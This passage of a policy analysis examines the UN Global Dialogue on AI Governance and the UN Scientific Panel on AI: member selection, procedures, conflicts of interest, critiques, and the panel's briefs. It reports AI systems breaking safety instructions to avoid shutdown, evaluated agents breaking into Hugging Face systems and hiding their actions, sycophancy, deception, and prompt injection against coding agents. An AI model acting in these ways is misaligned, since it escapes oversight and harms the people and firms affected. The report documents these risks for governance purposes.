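The day before the dialogue's ceremonial launch in September 2025, the United States opposed all multilateral AI governance initiatives at the Security Council, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The United States did take part in Geneva, at working level. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) recount in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty.

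Washington has put more effort into Pax Silica, its own initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Costa Rica and El Salvador, both prominent in the UN process, joined it in June 2026. Small countries evidently don't feel they have to choose between the two.

China has been much warmer towards the UN. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, welcomed both bodies at the launch as platforms for building consensus. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that he also called for equal participation, decision-making and benefits for all countries. This position appeals to developing countries, and supporting a forum that cannot bind anyone commits China to little.

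China is also building an alternative. At a conference in Shanghai less than two weeks after the Geneva session, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the gap between these two powers and everyone else as a central concern in Geneva. The dialogue can do little about that gap if both countries prefer to act through organisations they lead.

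### Did two days of talk change anything?

Aneja and Gupta think the dialogue fell short (*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). They credit the co-chairs with consulting widely. Over half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share. But they argue that researchers and affected communities documented many of AI's harms long ago, and that the UN has no authority to turn another discussion into enforceable commitments. Speakers also rarely identified the companies or governments responsible for the harms.

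The reply is that governments have to trust each other and share an agenda before they can agree on rules. Tanner and colleagues summarise a meeting of policy specialists held later in July, without naming the speakers. Several described Geneva as a glass half full, and more than one saw it as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear.

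IT-Online reports that over 500 submissions favored continuing the process beyond July and calls this a consensus. These submissions were about a third of the total and were written before the session took place, so they show hope for the process more than trust in it.

The co-chairs' conclusions are a better test of whether the participants built a shared agenda. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives their four points of "emerging convergence":

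- AI has great promise as well as wide-ranging implications, and countries need the capacity to use it well as well as access.
- Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

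Most of this was already in the resolution that governments had adopted by consensus a year earlier. The first point repeats the resolution's phrase "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications". The emphasis on children and the insistence that access alone is not enough are new, but they are modest gains.

None of the four points deals with testing advanced AI systems or keeping them under control, even though most groups outside government had ranked safety first. The summary also contains no red lines. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists several that campaigners wanted, including bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and lethal uses of AI. A ban on lethal uses would have been difficult in any case because the resolution excludes military AI, though Secretary-General Guterres still called for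 controls on autonomous weapons in his opening speech.

The critics are largely right about the results, but a two-day meeting in July was unlikely to produce commitments that governments had deliberately left out of its design. Aneja and Gupta usefully suggest that the next session separate well-documented harms from questions that still need discussion, and work on clear expectations for those harms. That would at least keep delegates from repeating the same conversation.

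### New York in 2027

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. In October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The panel's next annual report will inform the discussion.

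Williams and Cha also have to lead the consultations on common understandings, which makes their job harder than their predecessors'. They could start with Costa Rica's list, since governments can agree to use the same terms or report incidents in the same format without accepting a common law on AI. Any agreement will then go to the Assembly's review of the compact.

The dialogue's future after that is less certain. Some of the specialists at the July meeting said it has a mandate to meet only once more. But the resolution provides for annual sessions, though it names venues only for 2026 and 2027, and the Assembly may decide at the review whether to continue the dialogue.

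Guterres made a much bigger request on 23 November 2026, when he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The 2027 consultations are the closest the UN has to a negotiation on the subject, but they are meant to agree on priorities. Independent oversight would need a mandate that governments have not yet given to the panel or the Dialogue.

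## How the panel's design has worked in practice

### Forty members from 2,600 candidates

More than 2,600 people sought one of the panel's 40 seats. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres credits the selection to an "independent review" by the ITU, the UN's digital office and UNESCO. The review may have been independent of governments, but it was hardly independent of Guterres, since the digital office is part of his Secretariat.

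The General Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's 40 nominees in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations meeting record. The other 72 member states did not vote.

The United States asked for the recorded vote and objected to the panel's existence, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* reports. It argued that the UN was overreaching its mandate. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating the panel pass by consensus.

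Ukraine had a narrower complaint, about the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. The nominee, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at the state-controlled bank Sberbank and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. The UN General Assembly had barred UN employees from the panel, but not people who work for governments or state companies. Ukraine could not reject him alone, so it could only withhold its support from all 40 nominees.

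The membership respects the resolution's limits. The panel's *Panel Members* page lists 37 nationalities, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. The members' workplaces are less varied. Eight members hold posts at American universities, including scientists from Senegal, Iran, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The four who work for large American technology companies (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce) come from France, Ethiopia, Germany and Italy, so the cap on nationalities did not limit their number. Some members, such as Loreto Bravo in Chile and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende in Uganda, do work in their own countries, but nationality is only a rough guide to the problems a researcher sees every day.

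### How the panel runs itself

The resolution left the panel to set its own procedures for handling disagreements and conflicts of interest and for reviewing drafts. The panel first met on 3 March and had to give governments a report by early July, so it improvised these procedures as it worked.

Members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The two described the panel's methods to governments on 19 June, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript. Members ranked the seven working groups they might join, and anyone could attend another group's meetings or read its drafts. Each group had a volunteer facilitator who kept it on schedule but had no extra say. After meeting in Madrid in April, the panel added a small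 editorial group for urgent decisions. Most members had two or three meetings a week on top of their jobs.

Ressa said that any member could challenge wording, add evidence or record that they could not support a formulation, and that "dissent stays visible". It may be visible to members, but readers of the preliminary report, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published on 1 July, can't tell which points members disputed or how many objected. The report carries a disclaimer that it represents "a broad consensus" and that nobody has to endorse every point.

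The answer on conflicts of interest was weaker. The European Union asked what the panel does in practice about its members' ties to technology companies and national research institutes. Ressa listed four safeguards: a balanced membership, service as individuals, collective drafting and continued engagement with every region. None of them specifies when a member who works for Meta should withdraw from a discussion. UN regulations add a firmer rule, under which each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. But this rule does little about scientists who already share a company's outlook, since the company would rarely need to instruct them.

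Panel members reviewed one another's drafts. Neither co-chair described any outside review of the first report, and Bengio said the panel might arrange to consult outside experts later.

The panel differs most from the IPCC in speed. It went from appointment to publication in under five months, compared with six to seven years for the IPCC. At the launch, recorded on another UN Transcripts page, Ressa said the panel had written the report in about a month and a half, with figures running through May, which is more recent than a body working at the IPCC's pace could offer.

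The report shows signs of haste, though. In the chapter on the economy, the panel reports that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary gives the figure as "over 60%" of jobs, changes the starting year to 1945, and omits that the figure is for the United States. The error is small, but many officials will read only the summary, and an outside reviewer would probably have caught it.

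Money was tight too, because the resolution provided no funding. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, gave money or help in kind. The panel's secretariat writes that the panel could not have done its job without them. At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments to pay for more meetings like the one in Madrid.

United Nations University lent the panel three people to help with editing and drafting. They answer to the panel on content and to the university on administration. One of them is a Kevin Kohler, presumably the policy specialist whom GCSP has listed at the Simon Institute. This personal connection is the closest known link between the institute and the panel's published work. The institute is not known to have published an assessment of the appointments or the report.

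### What the preliminary report contains

The report's seven domains match the seven working groups. A finding from each gives an idea of the range:

| Domain | Example of a finding |
|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test written to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | In a Turkish trial, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in maths practice, but those who relied on it did worse in a later test |
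| Economy | Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms; Danish data show almost no effect |
| Security, systems and environment | Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code tricked AI coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones |
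| Culture, autonomy and child safety | In 11 countries, an estimated 1.2 million children have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes |
| Management, governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure real-world effects |

The panel states that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, will follow instructions. It cites laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but it may be too late to act by the time they have it.

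The panel names seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on employment and how much AI could help non-state groups cause a pandemic. The economic forecasts it cites range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. However, the panel doesn't grade its findings, so readers get little help distinguishing results based on a large trial from those based on a single early paper.

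The ban on military subjects has restricted the panel less than it might have. The panel leaves out autonomous weapons but devotes two pages to Mythos, an Anthropic model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Bengio argued in June that such abilities are a civilian matter because criminals and terrorists can use them too. By that reasoning, the ban excludes very little research on dangerous AI.

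Staying non-prescriptive was harder. Developing countries had asked in June for "concrete and actionable recommendations", which the resolution doesn't allow the panel to make. The panel doesn't label anything a recommendation, but it writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" and calls a UN platform for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists a "promising option". A government that disliked either idea could fairly call it a recommendation.

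### The criticism from Umeå

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published a week after the report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel was asking people to take its independence on trust, because outsiders have no means of checking it (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They stress that they have no evidence of capture.

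The panel names its donors but doesn't disclose the amounts, the conditions, or which donors gave money and which gave help in kind. It has published no declarations of its members' interests. Other scientific bodies handle members' interests better. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish individual declarations and to have a conflicts committee with rules on when members must withdraw. They also propose pooling donations, so that no government's money pays for a particular output, and separating the scientific work from the UN's digital office, which has its own policies to promote.

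This part of the criticism is hard to rebut, because publishing the declarations would take little effort and the resolution already requires members to make them. The drafting staff must answer to the panel on content, which is a step towards the separation that Tucker and colleagues want, but the head of the digital office still coordinates the secretariat.

They also find an inconsistency in the panel's evidence. The panel warns that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, but it relies on benchmark scores and other evidence from developers or organisations close to them. One example they give is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. This is not the best example, because the figures come from METR, an evaluation group that doesn't build frontier models. The pages on Mythos are a better one,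 because there the panel cites Anthropic's own publications. The panel could hardly avoid this when few outsiders had access to the model, but it could have marked which claims came from the company.

Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the panel puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, in line with the research interests of some prominent members, and gives existing harms "much thinner treatment". Only two of the eight sections in the panel's main chapter on evidence deal mainly with the abilities and control of advanced systems. The other six cover matters such as industry concentration, neglected languages, disinformation and children's rights. The critics are right that the panel never explains how it ranked its topics. Bengio told governments only that the members had chosen the most pressing themes relevant to policy.

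They also worried that governments might filter the panel's findings, as governments do with the IPCC's summaries. But the resolution gives governments no vote on the text, and the panel states that it had full discretion over the content.

Virginia Dignum, the second author, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, as the article discloses, and had received an endorsement for a seat on the panel. These ties don't weaken the argument, since anyone can check the report for missing amounts and declarations.

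### A dispute over the definition of AI

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) raises a more basic objection, to the panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". The definition mentions neither objectives nor design. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU's AI Act restored the idea of design a year later.

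Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, calls the result a "system from nowhere". He argues that if a definition leaves out the people who build AI, governments that rely on it will find it harder to hold those people responsible. He points to the panel's remark that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users. In his account, companies strengthened this habit by training the models on human ratings, then released them because their business depends on keeping users engaged. He wants the panel to follow climate scientists, who say plainly that human activity causes global warming.

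Salvaggio is right about the wording, because saying that chatbots developed a bad habit doesn't tell a regulator whom to regulate. But he overstates the case when he writes that the responsible people are effectively absent from the report. The panel reports that 91% of notable models in 2025 came from the private sector, and that many decisions about safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". Salvaggio himself quotes the panel's statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm.

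Salvaggio and Bengio disagree more deeply about deception. Salvaggio argues that models produce false statements because developers' prompts and training allowed it, and that talk of lying machines distracts from this. Bengio worries that systems may pursue aims nobody gave them, a possibility that would be ruled out in advance by a definition in which people set every objective. The two views are easier to reconcile than Salvaggio suggests, because a company can be responsible for a product that does something nobody there intended.

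### What the panel's defenders say

The panel is not known to have replied publicly to either article. The co-chairs had already answered a different criticism at the launch, where journalists pressed them on the lack of recommendations. A reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Another, from AFP, said the IPCC had spent its early years describing the science, and "it didn't work".

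Bengio replied that evidence and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. Scientists can still campaign for policies elsewhere, as he and Ressa do. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions is usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". This is a good defence of the rule, but it doesn't address the criticism from Umeå, because the panel could publish donations and dissenting views without becoming a political body.

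Ressa also called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Forty people had to agree on it, so the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. That should reassure readers who suspect alarmism. But the report may also leave out the members' more serious worries, which is one more reason to publish disagreements.

Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) credited the panel with reaching a consensus so quickly. Members from the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine's allies and Iran put their names to a single account of AI's dangers, something their governments have not done.

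### Two briefs since July

In its July report, the panel named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely subjects for its thematic briefs. Over the summer, however, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel therefore made the breach the subject of its first brief, published on 21 September.

The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. Researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. Bengio said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel's first explanation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. It is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt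 goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

The brief comes close to being an early warning, which the governments that wrote the resolution had removed from the panel's tasks. It appeared within months of the incident, while world leaders were gathering in New York. To publish that quickly, the panel released an "advance unedited version", again giving up some checking for speed. The choice of subject will also strengthen the suspicion in Umeå that frontier risks come first.

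UNIN's next brief, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* (UN library entry dated 20 November), describes what countries need in order to benefit from AI. The panel finds that they don't have to build frontier models, and that systems designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits. It also reports that users can get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Countries can look for such weaknesses themselves, using tests they develop with native speakers. This brief is much closer than the previous one to what developing countries had asked for in June, and governments can act on it without waiting for the full report in 2027.
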